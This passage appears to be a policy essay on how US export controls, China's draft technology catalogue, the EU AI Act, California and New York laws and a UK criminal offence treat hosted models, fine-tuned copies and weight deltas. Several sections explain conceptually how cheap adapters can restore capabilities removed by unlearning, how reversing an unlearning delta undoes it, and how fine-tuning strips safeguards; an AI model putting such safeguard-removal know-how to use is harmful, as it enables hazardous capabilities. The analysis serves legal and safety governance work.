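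If Anthropic was right, the marginal risk was tiny. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. That would be surprising if the risk were large, although officials had complained about a failed safeguard, not only about the model's abilities.

Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the licence requirement for a list of companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Access to both models had returned by 1 July. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 6 July lists the order as revoked.

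### The "is informed" letter

The department normally controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The department had no list entry to rely on for models because it had abandoned entry 4E091 the year before.

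The June letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. In Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the legal basis, the two provisions that the department cited look like a poor fit:

- 15 CFR 744.22 restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order applied to foreigners from everywhere, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.
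- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the export control statute of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This fits the subject better, but it still authorises controls only on exports.

The US government might have tried sanctions law instead, since its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a language model and its answers.

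### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Anthropic runs its models on its own servers and sends customers only the answers. For users inside the United States, the order therefore depended on whether answering a prompt "releases" the model to the person who typed it.

Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch. A user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not enough to count as one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

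The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this with its models. But engineers can also work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, slowly and imperfectly, and the rule on foreign persons inside the country still exempts object code. The analogy to object code is legally sound, though distillation may be much more practical than reverse engineering. Distillation also matters for deltas, since a distiller could store what was learned from the answers in an adapter for a public model.

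Rozenshtein also raises the theory that each answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing, for example, cyberattack software. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But the department's letter named two models rather than a category of answers, and most of the answers it blocked would have had nothing to do with weapons.

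In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The bill is fair but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already claims. A second bill, the ENFORCE Act, would let the bureau require licences for exporting AI systems that may threaten national security, according to American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

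Handing over the weights would be a much easier case for the government because weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control. Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. An article in Just Security adds that whoever has the weights can study the model to build a rival.

However, a control on weights alone would have done little in June. The weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 never left Anthropic's servers, so the control would have affected only foreign employees who worked with them directly, some of whom might have been best placed to fix the jailbreak.

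### The lawsuit

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington. It argues that neither the export statute nor the regulations treat using a hosted model as a release, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

The department lifted its order about a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The court appears not to have ruled on the main question. Limits on court review of export decisions were an obstacle from the start. For now, the department could send a similar letter to another company, which would have no precedent to rely on.

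### Adapters and altered copies of a named model

The June requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". A name is adequate for identifying a hosted service, because the company decides what runs under it, but it is much less precise for identifying model files.

If Anthropic had fine-tuned a copy of Mythos 5 for a bank and a foreign engineer had received the copy's weights during the ban, the engineer would have had nearly everything in Mythos 5. A court would probably have disregarded the file's different label. But a product name does not establish whether modified models are covered as clearly as the note on them in entry 4E091 did.

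Suppose the engineer received only an adapter made for the bank. The 2025 rule arguably covered adapters, but the ordinary meaning of "Mythos 5 Model" does not include an adapter, even one made to remove the model's safeguards.

The weight delta between Mythos 5 and an earlier version with the same architecture would be harder to classify. If the recipient has the earlier weights, the department could treat the delta like a decryption key, but an order that names only the model doesn't specify whether it should.

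Naming products lets the department act quickly. If an adapter turned out to be dangerous, the department could name it in a new letter the same evening, without first defining adapters in general. But an "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it, so it would not bind a stranger who posts a restoring delta under a pseudonym.

The order could also have delayed a delta that improved safety. Officials wanted the jailbreak fixed, and a fix made by retraining would have been a small change to the weights of Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully have accessed the model to work on that change until the company had a licence or the order ended.

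### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed a general rule that defines what it covers by numbers rather than by name. On 16 October, its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine.

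The details of the announcement are in an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an English-language explainer, gives the codes and thresholds of the main AI items and includes key Chinese phrases with a translation. Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, gives more of the technical tests. The table combines both accounts with the ministry's examples.

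| Item | Treatment | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service (266501J) | Prohibited | The training data |
| High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The intended use and a performance test |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | What the technology does |
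| Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Licence | The training data |
| The largest or most capable models (266504X) | Licence | Any one of three thresholds |
| Advanced agents (266505X) | Licence | Performance, such as planning at least 20 steps or coordinating at least 60 agents |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | What the technology does |

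A model falls under 266504X if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations when the company exports it. By the formula in the 2025 American rule, a simple network with two trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens. A model can therefore meet either the computing or the size threshold without meeting the other, because a smaller model can be trained on more text and a larger one on less.

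The ranking is the least predictable test, because a company cannot be sure where its model will rank until it is ready to export, and a model may come ninth in one evaluation and fourteenth in another.

The ministry has not said which models qualify. Rong thinks Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong puts it in the top ten.

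According to Rong's summary, 266504X restricts the "core technology" of these models. That almost certainly includes weights. Rong argues that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is exempt as public technology because its complete weights are on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, which makes sense only if the draft controls weights. The key checkpoints saved during training are also complete sets of weights, so they ought to count for the same reason. Token Runner's account of the annex includes no separate item for fine-tuned versions, adapters or partial weights. If the annex has none, officials would have to decide whether such a file is part of a model's core technology.

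### What China would leave open

A Chinese company could still sell access to a restricted model abroad. In answers carried by the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson said the controls on model exports would not cover programming interfaces, apps, websites or lightweight installation on users' devices. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own systems, but could get a licence automatically if it used its own cloud abroad.

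This is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which restricted answers from models whose weights had never left the country.

The draft excludes technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers, but covers new open-source releases, which qualify for automatic licences (Caixin, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026). The spokesperson described the process as close to "report and export". Beijing has reasons to keep it quick. Cheung and Wang see China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power, partly because domestic chipmakers can optimise their products for open models.

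One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, exporters must register on a government website before exporting any technology in the annex, including exports already under way. They have to register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- license it for use abroad;
- pass ownership or control of its owner to a foreign party;
- receive a notice from the ministry requiring registration in some other case.

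They give the names of both parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. Changes of control are probably on the list because of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose company moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. The government blocked the sale in April 2026.

Registration is not a licence, and it seems to be fast. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a state-media commentary of 22 October, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the same about some of its models. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that they were waiting for clearer operating guidance.

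No revised draft or final catalogue had appeared by 28 October, according to Token Runner, and the public could comment until 15 November.

### A delta under the Chinese thresholds

The three thresholds measure a whole model and give odd results for a delta. A plain delta for a model with two trillion weights contains two trillion numbers, so it would exceed the size threshold if officials counted the numbers in the file. A LoRA adapter with 1/128 as many would have fewer than 16 billion and fall far below the threshold, even if it changed the model's behaviour in the same way. Computing power is also a poor guide, because restoring a capability takes so little of it.

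Deltas are not ranked themselves, but applying one can change a model's ranking. If fine-tuning moves a model from eleventh place to tenth, the new version needs a licence that the original did not. Removing a hazardous capability would not usually exempt a model from the controls, because the ranking, like the benchmark comparison in 4E091, measures general ability.

Suppose a Chinese company keeps a hazardous model with two trillion weights secret but has published an unlearned version of it. The public version is exempt, and the original needs a licence. The delta between them should count as part of the original's core technology, since otherwise, as with 4E091, a company could export the secret model in two pieces, the public version and the delta. An explicit sentence in the final catalogue classifying such deltas as core technology would remove the doubt.

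Other items in the draft come closer to regulating deltas by what they do. The ban on malicious-code technology has no size threshold in the published summaries, so it could cover a small adapter that enables a public model to write malicious code. Yuyuan Tantian points out that the ban on using core data also applies regardless of model size. A short fine-tuning run on such data might be enough to make the resulting model unexportable. But core data is a category of Chinese national security law, and a delta that restores knowledge of pathogens from foreign journals would not need any. The draft's biomedical items include technology related to pathogenic microorganisms, and this entry might cover some deltas because of their content.

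The exemption for public technology weakens even the outright bans. A company may not export an adapter that generates malicious code, and an automatic licence should not be available for a banned export. But if someone posts the adapter anyway, the technology enters the public domain, and the exemption does not exclude technology that was published unlawfully. American export law has a similar gap for stolen weights.

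### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. He begins with the June order, issued when Anthropic could still switch its models off.

The best time to control a developer's own delta is just before release, when one known company has the file. China's registration duty applies at that point. Developers must currently state the technology and its use on the form. If they also had to state which capabilities a release adds or restores, and on which base model, officials would at least know what to test. However, the quick approval that makes the system tolerable for open-source developers leaves little time for testing.

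A delta made by an outsider has no equivalent moment, so the hosting sites and rented servers that MacCarthy wants to regulate are more promising places to intervene.

Some people oppose applying export controls to open models at all. An article in Just Security argues that the controls would require developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and it favors judging each model separately. Another article there adds that fine-tuning communities and developer networks now span every continent, so export controls can delay competitors but not determine who leads. Both arguments concern national competition more than hazardous files, whose spread may be worth delaying.

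The objection about domestic misuse is more serious for deltas. Emailing a restoring adapter to someone else within the United States or within China is not an export, so only rules that also apply inside the country can cover it.

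## European and Californian rules on who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act applies to models supplied within the Union, so unlike an export control, it can apply when the person who modifies a model and their customer are in the same country. Its duties for AI models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and first supplies it commercially under their own name, even free of charge. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, and so a new provider, but the text does not specify when. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, answered that question in July 2025.

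### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models that can do many different tasks competently. As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the operations used to train the original. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

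Many developers keep their training figures secret, so the Commission added fallback thresholds.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of it |
| Only that the original is a model with systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that the original is another general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10²² operations |

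A modifier who becomes a provider must document the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties cover only the modification and its data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

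The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough that regulators and customers need new documentation, and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. It also reasoned that the original provider of an advanced model could not reasonably foresee how such a change would affect the risk. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for those who modify large models.

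The European Commission originally planned a fixed threshold, which its April 2025 draft guidelines put at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's summary, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final version is far more lenient towards anyone modifying a large model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently cross the final threshold, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

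### A restoring delta under the rule

The Commission uses the same formula for training compute as the 2025 American export rule. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

and a threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose an outsider fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, about as much as in the longest Deep Ignorance run. That takes

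6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

or about 17,000 times less than the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the rule really compares amounts of text. The outsider would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the line.

At the price implied by the $50 estimate for the Deep Ignorance run, this fine-tuning would cost about $500, while reaching the threshold would cost more than $8 million. A 70-billion-parameter model might need more text than the smaller Deep Ignorance models to regain a capability, but the outsider could use a thousand times as much and still be well below the threshold. Even the draft's fixed threshold was more than 20 times too high to cover the 300-million-token run.

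Oddly, a modifier who cannot estimate the compute used to train this model faces a fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²², about 60 times stricter than the threshold for a modifier who can. Neither threshold covers the restoring delta.

### When a small change could still count

The General FAQ treats the one-third compute threshold as decisive, but in the guidelines it is only an indicator of a significant change. The Commission could therefore argue that a delta which restores a hazardous capability makes its author a provider, however little compute it took. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who are compliance professionals, read the guidelines the same way in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They warn that the threshold may miss changes that take little compute but alter a model's risks. They offer businesses two approaches. The first is to document every adaptation as a precaution. The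 second is to accept a provider's duties only when a change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or crosses the compute threshold. A company that takes the second approach must justify its judgement if regulators challenge it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Someone who posts a hazardous adapter could also argue that a hobby is not a commercial activity, or that an adapter cannot perform any tasks on its own and so is not a general-purpose model.

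The rule has several other gaps for restoring deltas:

- Genome and protein models generate neither language nor pictures, so they generally fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. Restoring viral data to Evo 2 would probably not make anyone a provider, whatever the training compute.
- An adapter trained on a closed model's private answers counts the operations used to generate those answers but not those used to train the closed model. The American export rule could count both.
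- A company can connect a filtered model to a library of hazardous documents without any training. Endal and colleagues describe a firm that linked GPT-4 to its customers' documents and concluded that it was not a model provider.
- Four companies could each add 10% to a model's original training in turn. Together they would exceed a third, but none of them would do so alone.

Merging two full models can have the opposite effect, because the provider of a merged model must include in its total compute the operations used to train all the weights that went into it. If two models like the one in the example count in full, the total is 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, although the merge itself takes hardly any computing. Merging the restoring adapter into one of them adds only 0.002% to that model's total.

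The one-third threshold never applies to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later development by that provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. A hazardous model and its developer's unlearned version of it are therefore legally one model. If that model has systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing and reducing the risk throughout the model's lifecycle, including any risk from a leaked delta between the versions. An outsider who makes an equivalent delta has no such duty unless the modification counts as significant.

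When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. That would often be the developer, which can also inspect the training data and refuse the job.

### Changes in 2026

The one-third rule appears not to have changed during the year, as the European Commission repeated the threshold and both fallbacks in an updated set of answers. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. If the review leads the Commission to raise the 10²⁵ presumption, the fallback for models with systemic risk will rise too.

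The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office still prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. This approach works better for a few large developers than for thousands of people uploading adapters.

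The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment to the Act, bans the supply of AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if they lack adequate safeguards. Both bans apply regardless of the size of the training run.

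The amendment is also relevant to responsibility for other people's changes. When regulators judge whether safeguards are adequate, they consider foreseeable ways to get around them "without significant technical modification". Fine-tuning a model from scratch might count as significant, but loading an adapter someone else made takes a few minutes and little skill. If loading an adapter does not count as significant, a developer may have to plan for adapters already in circulation.

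### SB 1047 and other people's changes

California's legislature had tried to assign this responsibility two years earlier in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill applied to "covered models", trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. For a model just over the main threshold, the fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the original compute, between the 25% in the American export rule and the Commission's third. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it was only 3%.

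Below that cut-off, a changed copy could be a "covered model derivative", which remained partly the original developer's concern. The definition had four parts:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy changed after training in ways unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

The cost condition in the third part looks like a drafting mistake. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $500 was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. If the user loaded the same change as a separate adapter, the result might have qualified as a copy combined with other software. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assumed the more sensible rule that a fine-tuned copy stays a derivative until it reaches the compute threshold.

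SB 1047 gave the original developer limited responsibility for what happened to its model. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. When testing the model, the developer had to consider what other people might do to it, including removing its safeguards. The developer had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not downloaded copies, which it had no way to switch off. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to a marginal-risk test.

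Developers of open-weight models still had reason to worry, because "reasonable care" had to cover changes made by other people. Dean Ball claimed that the bill would "outlaw open models". *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, written about an earlier version, replied that most open models were derivatives, whose developers had no duties of their own. If someone built on Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Meta remained responsible for safety. This reassured people who fine-tune models, but it also confirmed publishers' worry that they would be responsible for what others did with their models.

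Legislators also changed how the bill identified dangerous models. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz writes that an early version covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. An amendment removed this capability test and left the compute and cost thresholds.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. That objection applies even more strongly to weight deltas that restore hazardous capabilities.

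### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It has no separate category for derivative models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A person is a "frontier developer" only if they use, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. Someone who fine-tunes a frontier model for $500 therefore has no duties under SB 53.

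The original developer must publish a new transparency report before releasing a substantially modified version of its model. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a small delta from the developer could count as a substantial modification if it restored a dangerous capability.

A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, written before the bill passed, describes amendments requiring developers to disclose their own capability thresholds, report when a model exceeds them and document their response. The amendments also limited the term "large developer" to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, which legislators later raised to $500 million for the heaviest duties. SB 53 uses computing and revenue to decide which companies to regulate, which excludes an outsider's adapter, and then relies on the regulated companies to define dangerous capabilities.

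New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. The threshold for distilled models was lower because distillation can copy much of a large model's ability for far less than its original cost, but $5 million is still thousands of times the cost of a typical restoring delta. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Its planned start date is 1 January 2027.

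### Computing or capability

Companies can apply a compute test before they start work, which is its main advantage. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, but most developers can estimate the number of computing operations from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on its invoices can tell without a biosecurity expert that it is far below the threshold.

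The test's result is less certain if the original developer keeps its figures secret, and the test can apply to the wrong modifications. A company that trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens of Polish text becomes a provider, while someone who spends $500 restoring its knowledge of pathogens probably doesn't. The Commission's reasons for the threshold mostly concern documentation and copyright. The amount of new data is a sensible measure for those purposes, but the Commission gives little reason to think it measures danger.

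A capability test would measure what the modified model can do, so it could cover the $500 delta and leave out the Polish model. But the cost of testing is a serious problem. Cheap multiple-choice tests such as WMDP cannot settle whether a model has hazardous capabilities, and stronger tests need experts and sometimes sensitive material. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities, which gives a modifier who tests carelessly an advantage over one who tests thoroughly.

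Under a capability test, people could also be penalized for a weakness they did not create. Harmless fine-tuning can undo a safeguard such as circuit breaking, so a company could restore a hazardous capability without knowing it. The developer that relied on such a fragile safeguard would deserve much of the blame.

The Commission could keep the one-third threshold for documentation and add a separate indicator for hazardous changes. The indicator could cover anyone who releases a modification designed or advertised to restore a specified hazardous capability, or who has test results showing that it does. Most small firms would then need no new tests. Some people would avoid testing so they wouldn't find out, but a file's design and description would often still reveal its purpose.

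### When three parties each contribute a part

Suppose company A publishes a 70-billion-parameter model after using unlearning to remove the model's knowledge of pathogens. B posts an adapter that restores the knowledge, and C merges the adapter into the model and offers the result as a chatbot in Europe.

The AI Act might not require A, B or C to test for the restored capability. A's model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so A has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk anyway. Training B's adapter took far less compute than the one-third threshold. C's merge requires no training, and adding B's operations to A's hardly changes the total. C would be the provider of an AI system, but the Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to listed uses such as employment and law enforcement. Other laws, including criminal law, could still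 apply.

If training A's model had taken more than 10²⁵ operations, A would have to assess the risk of such changes. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models recognises that open weights are hard to monitor after release. The code therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards and documentation before release and to warn users about risks. This is a reasonable limit on A's responsibility, because A can test how easily others could restore the capability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but cannot supervise everyone who downloads the model.

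The original developer should answer for releasing a model whose safeguards fail under cheap and foreseeable fine-tuning, if the restored capability would be seriously dangerous. It should have a defence if it tested the model competently and the person who modified it used a new attack. Holding the developer responsible for every later change would amount to a ban on open weights, because no developer can rule out all such changes.

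B has the strongest responsibility for the adapter, even if B never runs the combined model, because B chose the data and usually knows what the file is for. The case is different if B publishes an unlearning delta and C subtracts it instead of adding it. C should then answer for the result if the original model is already public, but if the original is secret, B has in effect published it.

C has the last chance to prevent harm and can see how customers use the chatbot. If B labelled the file as a translation adapter, C may not know what capabilities it restores, so C's responsibility should depend on what a reasonable check would have found. A company selling a service to thousands of people should check more carefully than a student running the model on a laptop.

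This division works poorly if B is anonymous and C is a private user, which is when misuse is most likely. Regulators can then find only A, and they will be tempted to hold A responsible for what all three do. The AI Act's duties for model providers do not pass to the site where B posted the adapter, because the Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the repository that hosts it.

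## The British offence on abuse-image generators and the rules of hosting sites

British law applies more directly to the person who posts an adapter. In April 2026 Parliament created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool meant to generate child sexual abuse images. Because the offence depends on what someone made the tool for, a small adapter can qualify just as a complete model can, and it doesn't matter how much computing was used to train it.

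### The wording of the offence

The government introduced the offence through the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April 2026. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers England and Wales, and two matching sections cover Northern Ireland and Scotland. A person commits the offence by making or adapting "a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" abuse images. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use is also an offence. The wording reached roughly this form in March 2026, when ministers proposed what they called minor drafting changes to clarify the offence, according to the debate record republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

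A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", and an adapter is plainly the last of these. The word "facilitating" means that the offence can cover an adapter even though an adapter is useless without a base model. The 2025 American export rule left that point open.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, an offender sentenced to at least 12 months must also follow the notification rules for sex offenders. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, and a director who consents to a company's offence is guilty too.

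The offence appears not to have started by the end of 2026. Ministers must set the start date by regulations, but the commencement section leaves the Scottish and Northern Irish dates to the authorities there, so the three versions could start at different times. Only a first group of the Act's provisions began on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. In late August the official text still marked all three sections on image generators as "prospective". IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reported that offences concerning certain pornographic images took effect on 6 November, but that did not by itself start the offence on image generators.

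### What the government wrote about fine-tuned models

Section 72 has no official explanatory notes, so the government's main explanation is a *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet published in May. It describes offenders who fine-tune ordinary AI models to produce abuse images and sell the results to one another. The images were already illegal, but the fine-tuned models were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, had found a webpage that linked to models depicting 128 named victims.

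The factsheet refers to "optimised" and "fine-tuned" models and does not discuss adapters separately. The definition of a thing makes this omission fairly harmless.

The factsheet also says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no exemption for developers, but the offence covers only things that someone made or adapted for the prohibited use. A general image model does not meet that requirement merely because an offender could misuse it. A developer who learned of such misuse and kept selling the same model would probably still be outside the offence, but one who fine-tuned a version to attract those customers would be within it.

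### Purpose and the sign of a delta

A purpose test can cover the cheap restoring deltas that compute thresholds miss, and it doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper.

The offence can give odd results for an unlearning delta. A developer who publishes one to stop an image model producing abuse images has made it for a lawful purpose, so possessing it should not be an offence, even though an offender could subtract the same numbers to restore the ability. Someone who reversed the delta's sign and offered the file for restoring the ability would arguably have adapted it for the prohibited use.

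A delta that removes every safeguard from a model is harder to classify. Its maker may object to all restrictions and have no interest in abuse images, but the file would also help people make them. The offence does not require the prohibited use to be the file's only or main purpose, and it does not specify how a court should infer purpose from a file with many uses. The best evidence would usually be the training images, the description and where someone advertised the file, since prosecutors would otherwise have only the numbers in the file.

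### Defences and authorised testing

The defences leave very little room for ordinary research. A person accused of possessing a generator has a defence if they prove that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person accused of possessing or supplying one has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Neither defence covers making or adapting a generator. Further defences cover preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

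The Act's new Scottish offence on written guidance about child abuse has a defence of "legitimate reason" for possession. The generator offence has no equivalent defence, so an academic could not rely on good intentions alone.

This makes safety testing difficult. To find out whether a model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning, a developer might have to make the prohibited tool, much as OpenAI made a more dangerous version of gpt-oss. Even testing an unmodified model could produce illegal images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, acknowledged that companies were blocked from such tests or faced significant legal risk. As a result, they could not tell when safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked.

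The government's answer is a separate power to create a testing defence by regulations. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the Secretary of State would authorise testers under rigorous conditions. According to a government memorandum to the UK Parliament, ministers can also change the list of offences to which the defence applies. The factsheet gives the example of an organisation being allowed to possess a generator to learn what it can do. Permission to possess a model may not be enough for a developer who needs to fine-tune it, so the defence's usefulness depends on which activities the regulations allow.

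Advance authorisation is reasonable here because few people need to do this work. It would be a poor model for all research on restoring deltas, because independent teams in that field have repeatedly found weaknesses that developers missed.

### A second offence with a different test

The same Act created an offence concerning tools that make fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on it. An older British offence, in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, covers hacking tools.

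| | Abuse-image generators | Fake intimate image generators | Hacking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering, and obtaining for criminal use or supply |
| How a court judges purpose | Whether someone made or adapted the thing for the prohibited use | What a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances | What the accused intended or, for suppliers, believed was likely |
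| Defence for precautions | None | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | None |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |

The second offence is better suited to general tools. A disclaimer does not protect an app maker if everything else about the app suggests that it is for nudification, but the maker of a general image editor has a defence if it shows that it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. The law does not penalise mere possession of such a tool.

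### Counting the files people share

Hosting sites determine how easily most people can find an adapter, and researchers have measured this best for deepfakes of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute studied files on Hugging Face and Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They used metadata, the information a site displays about each file, to identify model variants made to depict a particular person.

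They found almost 35,000 such variants, mostly on Civitai, and many were LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 downloads each. About 96% depicted women, and the targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many descriptions indicated that the files were for making intimate images without consent.

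The count shows how widely people share these files, but not how many people download them, since one user may download hundreds. Metadata also does not show how people used a file, and a search of descriptions would miss files whose uploaders had disguised their purpose. The study was about deepfakes, which are not always sexual or illegal, so its totals do not measure the market in tools that the abuse-image offence covers.

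### Civitai and its payment companies

Civitai used to allow adapters depicting real people as long as nobody used them for sexual images. In May 2025 it banned models and images of real people, including innocuous ones.

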